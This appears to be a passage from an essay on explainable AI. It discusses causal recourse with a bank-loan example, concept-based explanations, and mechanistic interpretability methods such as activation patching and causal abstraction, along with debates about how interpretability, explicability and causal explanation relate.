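If many people topped up their accounts, savings would become a less reliable sign of prudence and the score would become less accurate. The bank might then give savings less weight, which would hurt people whose savings do reflect prudence. To avoid this, the bank could recommend only actions that raise repayment as well as the score. Researchers call this improvement-focused recourse, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) cites work on it. The bank would need to know what causes repayment, whereas it can find actions that win approval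 using only its own formula and the equation for savings.

### Explanations in terms of concepts

The features so far have been quantities that people recognise, such as income. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a user learns very little from "the verdict would change if these 300 pixels were darker". Bjøru and colleagues instead explain image classifiers with concepts such as grey hair or glasses. Their method, published in December 2025, supplements the classifier with a structural causal model of how the concepts affect each other. It also uses a generator, a program that alters a photograph to match a new list of concepts.

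They measure a concept's importance by its *probability of sufficiency*, which is the probability that changing the concept would be enough to change the verdict:

P( ŷ_do(z = z′) = ŷ′ | x, ŷ )

Here x is the photograph, ŷ is the classifier's actual prediction, ŷ′ is a different prediction, and z′ is the new value of the concept z. The method sets the concept to z′ and uses the causal model to work out how the other concepts might change. It then generates a picture for each possible combination of concept values, runs the classifier on the pictures, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that change the prediction.

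Bjøru and colleagues tried this on a neural network that classifies photographs of celebrities as young or old. For people without grey hair whom the network had classified as young, adding grey hair would change the classification with probability 0.318 overall, 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses to people without them would change it with probability only 0.002. A developer could treat the result for grey hair as a sign of possible bias and investigate further. But Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the generated pictures of people with grey hair were poorer in quality, which may have contributed to the result.

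The causal model makes a difference when one concept affects others. Making someone old also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. For one woman's photograph, the method estimated a probability of 0.121 that the network would classify her as old if she were old. When the researchers treated the concepts as independent, the probability was 0, because the network still classified her as young when the generator aged her without adding grey hair or glasses. The difference was much smaller on average across all the people in the sample whom the network had correctly classified as young, at 0.972 with the causal model and 0.966 with independent concepts.

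The method requires much more than LIME or SHAP:

- **Labels.** Someone has to record which concepts appear in each photograph.
- **A generator.** It should change the chosen concepts and nothing else. Theirs could also shift a person's apparent age slightly, which might tip a borderline verdict.
- **A causal graph.** Software proposed one from the data, a language model chose the direction of the arrows, and the researchers imposed some constraints. For instance, they treated age and gender as independent, although the two are correlated in the data, because they judged the correlation to be spurious.
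- **Structural equations.** Grey hair depends on age and gender in the graph, and there are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for how it might do so. The researchers allowed five of them, partly by ruling out any rule that gives people grey hair when they are young but not when they are old.

The framework also assumes that the chosen concepts are independent of everything else in the picture. The experiment didn't meet this assumption, because the generator used the whole original photograph as "everything else". Bjøru and colleagues checked that the old concepts had gone by inspecting the generated pictures, which is weak evidence.

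They also trained the classifier, the generator and parts of the causal model on the same photographs. If two concepts happen to occur together in those photographs, the generator may change both under the name of one, and the explanation would hide a fault it should reveal. The causal model can help, since a person may notice a false connection in it and remove it. The experiment demonstrates how the method works, but for these reasons it doesn't show that the explanations are reliable.

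### What if nobody knows the graph?

The main objection to all of these methods is that people rarely know the causal graph. The bank's records show that income and savings have a correlation of 0.5, but not why. Higher incomes may lead to higher savings, as in the loan example. Savings may raise income, for instance by paying for training. Or something else, such as education, may raise both. Each possibility can produce exactly the same records of income and savings, but they give our applicant different explanations and different advice:

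| Reason for the correlation | Causal Shapley value, income | Causal Shapley value, savings | Income rise needed | Savings rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Savings affect income | −0.75 | −2.25 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Something else affects both | −1 | −2 | 3 | 1.5 |

An analyst who picks the wrong row will produce a precise but wrong explanation. The marginal values and the counterfactual explanations don't have this problem, because they describe only the program.

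Partial causal knowledge can narrow the possibilities. With Heskes and colleagues' method, a user who doesn't have a complete causal graph can sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and say whether the features within each group are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect one another. In the bicycle example, the researchers knew that the season affects the weather but not how temperature, humidity and wind affect each other, so they put the weather features in one group.

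Suppose the bank knows only that savings don't affect income. That rules out the second row of the table. If income raises savings and education raises both, the causal value for income lies between those in the other two rows, −1.5 and −1. The bank could then honestly tell her that she needs a pay rise of between 1.5 and 3.

Bjøru and colleagues calculated ranges for a different case, in which the analyst knows the graph but not the equations. Their method finds the lowest and highest probabilities that any equations consistent with the graph and the data could produce. The ranges in their examples were narrow. The range was 0.121 to 0.138 for the woman's photograph, and 0.401 to 0.442 for an example about whether makeup would lead a classifier to call young women attractive. Treating the concepts as independent in the makeup example gave 0.353. That is below the range, so if the graph is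 right, the analyst can tell that this estimate is wrong without knowing the equations.

Bjøru and colleagues warn that the range can run from 0 to 1 for unusual cases. Two sets of equations could then fit the data equally well and give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty. This is a serious limitation because unusual cases are often the ones that most need explaining. The ranges also don't account for mistakes in the graph, such as an arrow that points the wrong way.

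Their graph also contains no hidden common causes. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticises earlier causal methods for assuming that no unmeasured factor influences both the features and the model's predictions. It argues that this assumption fails when an explanation uses human-interpretable features instead of pixels. In celebrity photographs, for example, the photographer's lighting might make a person's hair look greyer and also change other details that the classifier uses.

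The bank can still give some advice without knowing the graph. A pay rise of 3 or a savings rise of 1.5 would be enough for approval in every row of the table. But this guarantees only approval, not that she would repay.

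## Is mechanistic interpretability a form of causal explanation?

In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers study a neural network's internal parts to try to work out which algorithm the network has learned. This work is harder to place among the three goals than the methods covered so far. Its name suggests interpretability, but researchers do it after training, on networks that nobody can read. They work mostly by intervention, which is how people establish causes.

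### A neural network is a causal model

When a network processes an input, each neuron uses a fixed function to calculate a number, called its *activation*, from earlier activations. The network is therefore a structural causal model whose variables are the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the inputs, with their probability distribution, as the background factors. The causal diagram is then the network's *computation graph*, which shows which calculations feed into which. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) notes that structural causal models can also represent ordinary algorithms, so researchers can compare a network with an algorithm in the same terms.

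Researchers can find out what causes a network's outputs, whereas the bank couldn't learn from its records what makes people repay. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights determine what would happen if any activation had a different value. Researchers can also set any activation and rerun the network, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. A list of the weights is therefore a complete causal explanation of the network, but it doesn't help anyone understand what the network is doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simpler causal model that people can follow and that is still true of the network.

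### Activation patching

The basic experiment is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Suppose a language model reads "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a pen to" and correctly predicts "Ann". A researcher wants to know where the model keeps track of who is giving. She proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the model on this sentence, called the *base*, and records its prediction.
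2. She runs it on a *source* sentence, "Carl and Dana went to the shop. Carl gave a pen to", and stores the activations. The model predicts "Dana".
3. She runs the base sentence again, but at one place in the network she overwrites the activations with the stored ones. The model calculates everything after that point as usual.
4. She compares the new prediction with the old one, and repeats the experiment at other places.

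If the prediction stays "Ann", the activations she replaced make no difference to this answer. If it becomes "Dana", they probably carry the name the model is about to output. The most interesting result would be "Bob", which is wrong for the base sentence and absent from the source. It would suggest that the activations record whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, since the giver is mentioned first in the source sentence.

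Geiger and colleagues connect patching with mediation analysis, which came up in the asthma case. Changing the whole input has a total effect on the output, and patching measures how much of that effect passes through one place in the network. They contrast patching with *ablation*, in which researchers replace activations with zeros, averages or noise. Ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it.

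Patching also improves on an older technique called *probing*, in which researchers train a small model to predict a quantity from the network's activations. According to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a probe can succeed on activations that play no part in the network's behaviour. If the bank's network encoded an applicant's age in some neurons but never used it, a probe would find the age, while patching those neurons would leave the score unchanged.

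### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

Patching can test a hypothesis about a whole algorithm. "Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" uses a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose a researcher thinks it first calculates a + b, stores the result in a group of neurons, and then adds c. She runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the activations of those neurons with the ones from a run on (4, 5, 6). If she is right, this changes the stored sum from 3 to 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Geiger and colleagues call this an *interchange intervention* and propose using the term interchangeably with activation patching.

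An answer of 12 would support her hypothesis less than it seems to, because it would also fit two rival hypotheses. If the neurons held b + c, the network would calculate 1 + 11 = 12. If they held a + c, it would calculate 10 + 2 = 12. A different source input, such as (2, 5, 9), separates the three:

| What the neurons hold | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
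| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a only | 9 | 7 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

Researchers therefore repeat the intervention on many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the neurons really held b + c and the numbers were random integers from 1 to 10, the hypothesis that they hold a + b would score only about 0.07.

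The theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*. It needs a map, τ, that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, for example by reading certain activations as "a + b = 9". It also needs a matching rule, ω, that translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

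τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. To translate the network into the algorithm, the researcher ignores some neurons, groups others, and merges ranges of activations into single values such as "true".

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a network they built by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are only 81 inputs, so the researchers could check every intervention the test allows, and the algorithm passed them all. For large networks, researchers can check only a sample of the interventions.

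Real networks usually represent a quantity as a weighted combination of many activations rather than in its own group of neurons, much as prudence in the loan example is S − 0.5·I. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such a combination by adjusting its weights, leaving the network itself unchanged, until swapping the combination between runs gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used this kind of search on Llama, a family of language models, and argues that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as days of the week. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returned to adding three numbers, this time with the language model GPT-2 small. Because an algorithm may describe a network only partly, it compared hypotheses about which two numbers the model adds first, layer by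 layer.

### A commercial language model

Researchers have also intervened on commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more readable network to reproduce the outputs of some of the model's layers. Each unit in this second network, called a *feature*, tends to respond to one recognisable idea.

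When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and features related to Texas were active during the computation. The researchers suppressed those features and activated features related to California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state in a separate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

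The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this figure doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour they could explain in general. They also say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

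An algorithm that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler steps in many ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

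Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies that researchers use. The first starts by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when researchers remove everything else, and then interprets its neurons. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. They tried two algorithms, found both, and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

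Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the layer size from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

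When researchers cut out a circuit and run it alone, they learn what it can do without the rest of the network, which may differ from what it does as part of the network. Two circuits could each be enough to compute XOR, just as income and savings were each enough for approval by the lender in our first section. These findings conflict only if someone claims that one of the circuits is *the* way the network computes XOR.

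Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets her do so. Physics, for example, has rival formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough for people who do want a single one, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different account for having one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests, which would also require researchers to justify leaving out parts of the network. They admit that the problem may not carry over from toy networks to language models, but think that someone would need to show why.

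Another possible reply is that the competing circuits are the same mechanism described in different ways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) produced different circuits by varying the analysis in ways that researchers could defend, and found that these circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The paper focuses on explanations filed as evidence rather than published as research. An auditor who receives one circuit from a company would want to know whether an equally reasonable analysis would have produced a different one.

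### A flexible enough map can make any algorithm fit

A more basic problem is that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map between network and algorithm can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a limit and under a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

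The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose one layer stores a, b and c without adding anything. A sufficiently flexible map can calculate a + b from the three stored numbers. When the researcher replaces 3 with 9, the map can also supply a setting of the layer that makes the rest of the network output 12. The network then passes the test even though the map has done the addition.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. On the pair-comparison task that Geiger and colleagues used, a flexible map achieved over 80% interchange intervention accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on predicting who receives something in a sentence like the one about Ann and Bob. The algorithm for this task first works out the order in which the names appear. The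 map reached 100% for models of every size before they had any training, although the two smallest can't do the task even when fully trained. Because untrained networks can pass this test, passing it can't show that a network has learned the algorithm.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can pick out weighted combinations of activations but can't do much other calculation. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do seem to store information this way, and Sutter and colleagues cite work that finds non-linear encoding more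 widely. A researcher who allows only linear maps could therefore miss something the network computes, while one who allows any map can find things it doesn't compute. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to choose a limit in between.

Another reply is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map did badly, which suggests that it had memorised particular names. This reply seems to me more useful, since researchers don't need to know in advance how a network stores information. It is only a partial solution, because the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, including in untrained models. Researchers have to decide how different the new cases should be, and they should also check the same map on an untrained network.

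### Explanations as statistical estimates

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" proposes a general way to deal with these problems. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe had some success predicting this from the activations.

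The paper's position is that an explanation is a surrogate, like the ones LIME fits, but one that should answer causal questions about the network's internal parts. Researchers have to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will allow, and a measure of error, D. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

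Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. It equals 1 − L when the questions are about the network's output after each interchange and every wrong answer counts as an error of 1. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only allowed explanation with the lowest error.

In the adding example, a researcher who looks only at the network's answers to ordinary sums can't tell which pair of numbers it adds first, because every order gives the right total. Interchange interventions can separate the hypotheses, provided she doesn't use only pairs like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). If one explanation answers every question perfectly, asking more questions can only reduce the number of rivals that do the same. The paper recommends richer questions of this kind when a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. When too many explanations fit because the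 allowed ones are too flexible, as with Sutter and colleagues' maps, it recommends allowing fewer.

It also recommends that researchers report their uncertainty and run the same analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. Twenty copies are enough to get a p-value just below 0.05, if the real network beats them all. This would catch many false discoveries, but the paper calls it a low bar. A result that beats every random network could still fit several incompatible algorithms.

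Some researchers are realists about mechanisms, and think a network implements one particular algorithm whether or not we can find it. The paper argues that realists need evidence that singles out that algorithm, which gives them even more reason to care about identifiability. Others judge explanations by their practical usefulness. The paper treats this view favorably but argues that usefulness needs the same checks, since an explanation can look useful on a benchmark that a random network would also have passed.

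### Causal about the model

Mechanistic interpretability produces causal explanations in the sense used here, because it shows what would change in a network's output if part of the network changed. The objections apply mainly to how researchers interpret the results. For example, switching one set of features for another in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and that remains true whichever algorithm researchers propose to describe the model. The claim that those features represent the U.S. state, and that the model uses them as a step in its reasoning, is a hypothesis that explains this result.

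LIME and SHAP intervene on a model too, but only on its inputs. Geiger and colleagues note that LIME gives the same explanation for any two models with the same behaviour, whatever happens inside them. LIME couldn't distinguish a program that calculates the bank's score from one that looks the score up in a table. Patching could tell them apart, because only the first program has intermediate results to replace.

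Suppose the bank uses a neural network that gives the same scores as its formula, and an analyst suspects that the network first estimates prudence and then calculates 2·I + 2·P. She runs the network on our applicant, whose income is −1 and whose prudence is −0.5. In the neurons that she thinks hold the prudence estimate, she substitutes the values they take for someone with an income of 1 and savings of 1.5, whose prudence is 1. The score rises from −3 to 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 0, as she predicted. If the neurons had held savings instead, the score would have risen to −1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2.

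The analyst has learned something about how the network works that its formula doesn't show. But she hasn't learned whether saving more makes people repay better, because her intervention changed only the network's estimate of our applicant's prudence, not the applicant. A bank could train exactly the same network on records from either of our two populations, the one where savings help people repay and the one where they don't, and every patching experiment would give the same result.

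Researchers can extend the causal model beyond the network to include the world that produces its inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the quality of a restaurant's food affects what a customer writes in a review, and the review affects the rating that a network predicts. This lets researchers ask how better food would change the prediction. But someone has to supply the part of the model that covers restaurants and customers, because the network's activations don't contain it.

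Whether the result also counts as interpretability depends on its size. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting components, so a circuit with thousands of parts could pass every causal test and still be impossible to follow. A small circuit that passes makes the network more interpretable after training, in Gambhir and colleagues' sense, though Rudin would still call it an explanation of a black box. The distinction between explaining a black box and designing an interpretable model is not completely sharp. "Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks" uses interchange interventions during training to push a network towards an algorithm that its developers chose in advance, which is partly interpretability by design.

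Our applicant could do nothing with a list of neurons, or with a statement that the bank had patched them. A usable notice would have to say something like "We use your savings relative to your income to estimate how careful you are with money, and our estimate for you was below average". Asking the model to explain itself would be a poor substitute. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

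## Can one of the three goals be reduced to another?

Some researchers think interpretability, explicability and causal explanation are not separate goals. They argue that every request for an explanation is a request for causes, or they define interpretability to include causal knowledge. Others think there are several kinds of explanation and that none can replace the rest. A few doubt that interpretability is worth pursuing for its own sake.

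In *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) reviewed how the literature connects causality with explanation. One view they describe is that access to a causal model is itself an explanation. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) defends a similar view with two theorems.

### Six questions and two theorems

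Karimi argues that there is a correct explanation to compare explanation methods with, the true causal model of the system, though it is hard to find. Researchers often say that no correct explanation exists and that this is why they can't agree on methods. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions and assigns each to one of Pearl's three levels of causation.

| Question | Pearl's level | Example from the bank |
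|---|---|---|
| 1. What explains the distribution of the data? | Association | Why do applicants' incomes and savings vary as they do? |
| 2. What underlying factors generate the data? | Association | What produces a person's savings? |
| 3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs? | Intervention | How does the score respond to savings? |
| 4. How do the model's internal mechanisms function? | Intervention | What steps lead to the score? |
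| 5. Why does the model make a specific decision? | Counterfactual | Why did our applicant get −3? |
| 6. Why would the decision differ for a different input? | Counterfactual | Why would savings of 0.5 have been enough? |

The first theorem is that the true structural causal model is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely. This mostly restates the purpose of such a model, which is to give the distribution of the data, the result of any intervention and the answer to any counterfactual question.

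The second theorem is that the true model is also necessary for answering all six questions correctly. Anyone who uses a model that differs from it in even one equation, or in the distribution of the background factors, will get at least one of them wrong.

### How much does the second theorem prove?

The second theorem follows almost immediately from a definition and an assumption. Let M be the true model, M′ any other model, and Q(M) the answer to question Q under M.

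1. By definition, an answer to Q is correct only if it equals Q(M).
2. By assumption, if M′ differs from M, then Q(M′) differs from Q(M) for at least one of the six questions.
3. Therefore M′ gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions.

Someone who doubts that we should judge explanations by their agreement with a causal model will reject the first line, and the theorem gives her no reason to accept it.

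The assumption in the second line is also doubtful. In the loan example, income equals a background factor with a variance of 1. Suppose an analyst instead writes I = 2·U₁ and gives U₁ a variance of 0.25. Her model has a different equation and background distribution, but every question about income, savings, repayment and the score has the same answer in both models. Only question 2 could distinguish them, and only if we count the units of an unobserved factor as a fact about the world. Karimi defends the assumption in an appendix for models that imply the same records but have arrows pointing in different directions, whereas these two models have the same arrows.

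The theorem does have some substance when models disagree about something important. For example, an analyst can't tell from the bank's records whether savings help people repay, and one who guesses wrong will also be wrong about the effect of changing someone's savings. But this is Pearl's point about observation and intervention, and it affects only some questions. The same analyst would still be right about why the bank refused our applicant and how large a pay rise would get her approved.

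In his appendix, Karimi makes the stronger claim that the six questions cannot be answered without causal information. The first question seems to be an exception under his own definition, since a correct answer only has to match the distribution of the data, and he notes that different causal models can share the same distribution.

### An ideal for explanations

Karimi denies that his argument is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which has the lowest error rate possible with the available features. Researchers rarely have access to this classifier, but it defines the limit of prediction. In his view, the true causal model defines the limit of explanation in the same way, and practical methods are attempts to approximate it.

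The comparison with the Bayes-optimal classifier only partly supports Karimi's argument. People already agree that a classifier should make few errors, and the Bayes-optimal one provably makes the fewest. Karimi has no such independent standard, because he defines a correct explanation as one that agrees with the true model. Developers can also measure a classifier's errors on new cases, but the bank can't use its records to measure how wrong it is about the effect of savings.

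His claim that a causal ground truth would bring agreement is easier to test, because we sometimes have the whole causal model. We know every equation in the loan example, so we can calculate the marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values for our applicant's −3. But the right one to put in the notice still depends on what she wants to know.

Karimi recognises part of this problem. He says that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts people use, and that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem about the one true model, since someone has to choose the variables first. He also reports the objection that people reason about objects and forces in ways that structural causal models may not capture. If people mostly explain things in ways these models can't express, his thesis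 would need a different kind of causal model.

His practical advice is more moderate than the theorems. He accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for someone who just wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal knowledge people need depends on their objective. For high-stakes decisions he recommends approximate causal models, because a change in circumstances typically alters one causal mechanism and leaves the others intact. For example, if a tax moved everyone's savings to −1, R = 2·I + 2·P would still predict repayment, but the bank's R = I + 2·S would not. This is a good argument for using causal knowledge where it matters, but it doesn't show that every explanation is causal.

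In *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) make a weaker, more defensible claim. They accept that statistical methods may be enough for a single objective, such as making decisions independent of gender in a fixed dataset. They think causal reasoning becomes necessary when a developer also wants accuracy, privacy or explainability, because the developer then has to know which correlations reflect stable mechanisms. They support this with cases from the literature and a simulation. A purely statistical method that reliably met several of these objectives in new circumstances would be evidence against their claim.

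*Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and Von Luxburg, 2025) offers an alternative to the causal reduction, arguing that explanations are statistics of complicated functions. Like an average, an explanation can be a precise summary whose meaning people still have to work out. A marginal Shapley value fits both the causal and the statistical accounts, since it comes from intervening on a program's inputs and is also an average over a population.

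### Whose causal model?

It is unclear whether Karimi's "true model" is a model of the world or of the network. His theorems are about the process that generates the data, and in a footnote he distinguishes the causal model of the world from the predictive model that needs explaining. But he also treats a neural network as a causal model whose variables are its layers and outputs. He suggests that a question such as "Why are most successful applicants male?" concerns the model of the world, while a question about feature weights concerns the model of the network.

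In the loan example, the world's model consists of the four equations for income, prudence, savings and repayment. They don't include the bank's score, so even someone who knew them perfectly couldn't explain why the bank refused our applicant. The bank's formula explains the refusal but not repayment. The first theorem therefore holds only for a model that combines the four equations with the bank's formula. Karimi's proof assumes such a model when it counts the AI system's inputs and outputs among the variables.

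Karimi argues that question 3 requires causal knowledge because a hidden factor might influence both the inputs and the output, or the output might cause the inputs. This argument conflates repayment with the bank's score. Both dangers are real if the output is repayment. If the output is the bank's score, a hidden factor such as the applicant's prudence can affect it only through the savings figure, and the score does not cause the figures from which the computer calculates it.

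Karimi also criticises LIME for changing inputs independently when the features affect one another in the world. Changing them independently is appropriate when the question is about the program, as Janzing and colleagues argued for SHAP, although the resulting unrealistic combinations of inputs can cause problems in practice.

His thesis is therefore much less demanding for models, which people can test by running them, than for the world.

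### Interpretability that includes causal knowledge

Other authors build causal knowledge into the definition of interpretability. Tomova, Gilthorpe and colleagues, in *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, a 2022 abstract by epidemiologists, distinguish three properties by the questions they answer:

- *Transparency*: what is in the model?
- *Explainability*: how does the model work?
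- *Interpretability*: why does the model work this way?

Explainability requires transparency, and interpretability requires both. A model can be explainable to people who don't know what its variables mean outside the model. To interpret it, they also need to know the context and how all the relevant variables are related, which Tomova and colleagues describe as causal knowledge. In their abstract, Tomova and colleagues object that people confuse these terms, but they appear to do the same when they call *explainability* the richer form of understanding in the paragraph on interpretability.

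By these definitions, a loan officer who can calculate f = I + 2·S in her head has only explainability. For interpretability, she would also need to know that savings stand in for prudence. That knowledge is close to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, so the two labels are nearly reversed.

Tomova and colleagues also claim that algorithms can be fair and just only with full interpretability, which, unlike a definition, evidence could refute. Leblanc notes that researchers mostly establish aspects of fairness statistically, and an auditor can compare approval rates for men and women without knowing how all the variables are related. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) adds that explainable AI could not address many aspects of fairness, such as who framed the problem and who is responsible.

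Tomova and colleagues could reply that statistics don't show whether a difference is unfair. If women get fewer loans, a regulator may need to know whether the cause is the bank's formula or how employers pay women. This is a strong reply, but it is mainly an argument for causal knowledge about people. The regulator could have that knowledge without being able to read the bank's model, which is a reason to keep the two goals separate.

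Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) also distinguish "how" from "why" in *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. For them, interpretability answers "How?" by making a model's inner workings clear, and an explanation answers "Why?" about a prediction. They argue that anyone who fully understands how a model behaves also knows why it made a prediction, but not the reverse. The bank's formula is therefore enough to answer both of their questions, because their "why" is about our applicant's −3. Tomova and colleagues instead want to know why savings count double, which the formula doesn't show.

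Neto and colleagues adapt Pearl's three levels to explanation methods and apply them to 81 papers on biometric systems such as face recognition. Saliency maps are at the first level because they show which part of an image mattered but not what about that part mattered. LIME is at or near the second because it intervenes on the input. The third level requires a complete understanding of the causal relationships inside the network, so that people can work out counterfactuals without rerunning the network.

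They want a causal model of the network, which they expect to differ from a causal model of the world, and they suggest comparing the two to find bias. In their example, a network has learned a causal connection between gender and lower wages, and the comparison reveals this bias. But if employers pay women less for the same work, the connection also exists in the world, and the comparison would not reveal the bias.

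The claim that understanding "how" a network works includes understanding "why" it makes a given prediction depends on what counts as full understanding. A complete list of the network's weights wouldn't be enough. If researchers had a complete and readable account of a network and still couldn't explain its individual predictions, that would count against the claim.

### Four kinds of explanation

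Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that people ask for four kinds of explanation and that none of them absorbs the others:

- A *diagnostic* explanation identifies what in the model led to a particular output, such as the part that savings played in our applicant's −3.
- An *expectation* explanation describes how the model behaves in general. For example, one more unit of savings always adds 2 to the score if income stays the same.
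- An *explication* makes an output understandable to a particular person, as a good notice would for our applicant.
- A *role* explanation justifies using the model in its social setting. It might cover why the bank lets a formula refuse loans and who can overrule it.

The three goals depend on each other. An explication should rest on an accurate diagnosis, or the person receiving it may clearly understand something false. But success at one goal doesn't guarantee success at another. Yao compares a diagnosis to the data from an aeroplane's flight recorder. Investigators need the data, but their report also has to cover the crew, the maintenance and the operating procedures, and recommend how to prevent another accident.

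Yao's pluralism is itself based on causation. Yao adopts the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y, and separates the four kinds of explanation by where someone would have to intervene to get what she wants. Karimi could take this as support. But his six questions don't cover whether an applicant understands a notice, which depends on its wording and on what she already knows, or whether the bank should use the formula at all. Yao's scheme also has a gap, because none of its four kinds covers what makes people repay.

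If pluralism is right, improving one kind of explanation shouldn't reliably improve the others. The evidence so far fits this. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing people a small model's weights helped them predict its output but made them worse at correcting its serious mistakes. Pluralism would look much weaker if experiments found that one explanation was consistently best for developers, applicants and regulators. It matters less whether there are exactly four kinds of explanation, since Yao says the taxonomy is neither complete nor the only possible one.

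Other work supports the general idea without using these categories. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) say that the requirements for an explanation depend on its function, its users' knowledge and the information available. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) holds that an explanation is always for someone and about something, and that designers should consider both.

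### Do interpretability and explainability need each other?

Leblanc argues that interpretability and explainability make up for each other's faults, which would be hard to understand if one were just a version of the other. For example, TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, can give a nonzero value to a feature that has no influence on the prediction. A user can see this mistake if the tree is small enough to read. With a black box, she has to trust the value or compare it with another explanation that has the same problem.

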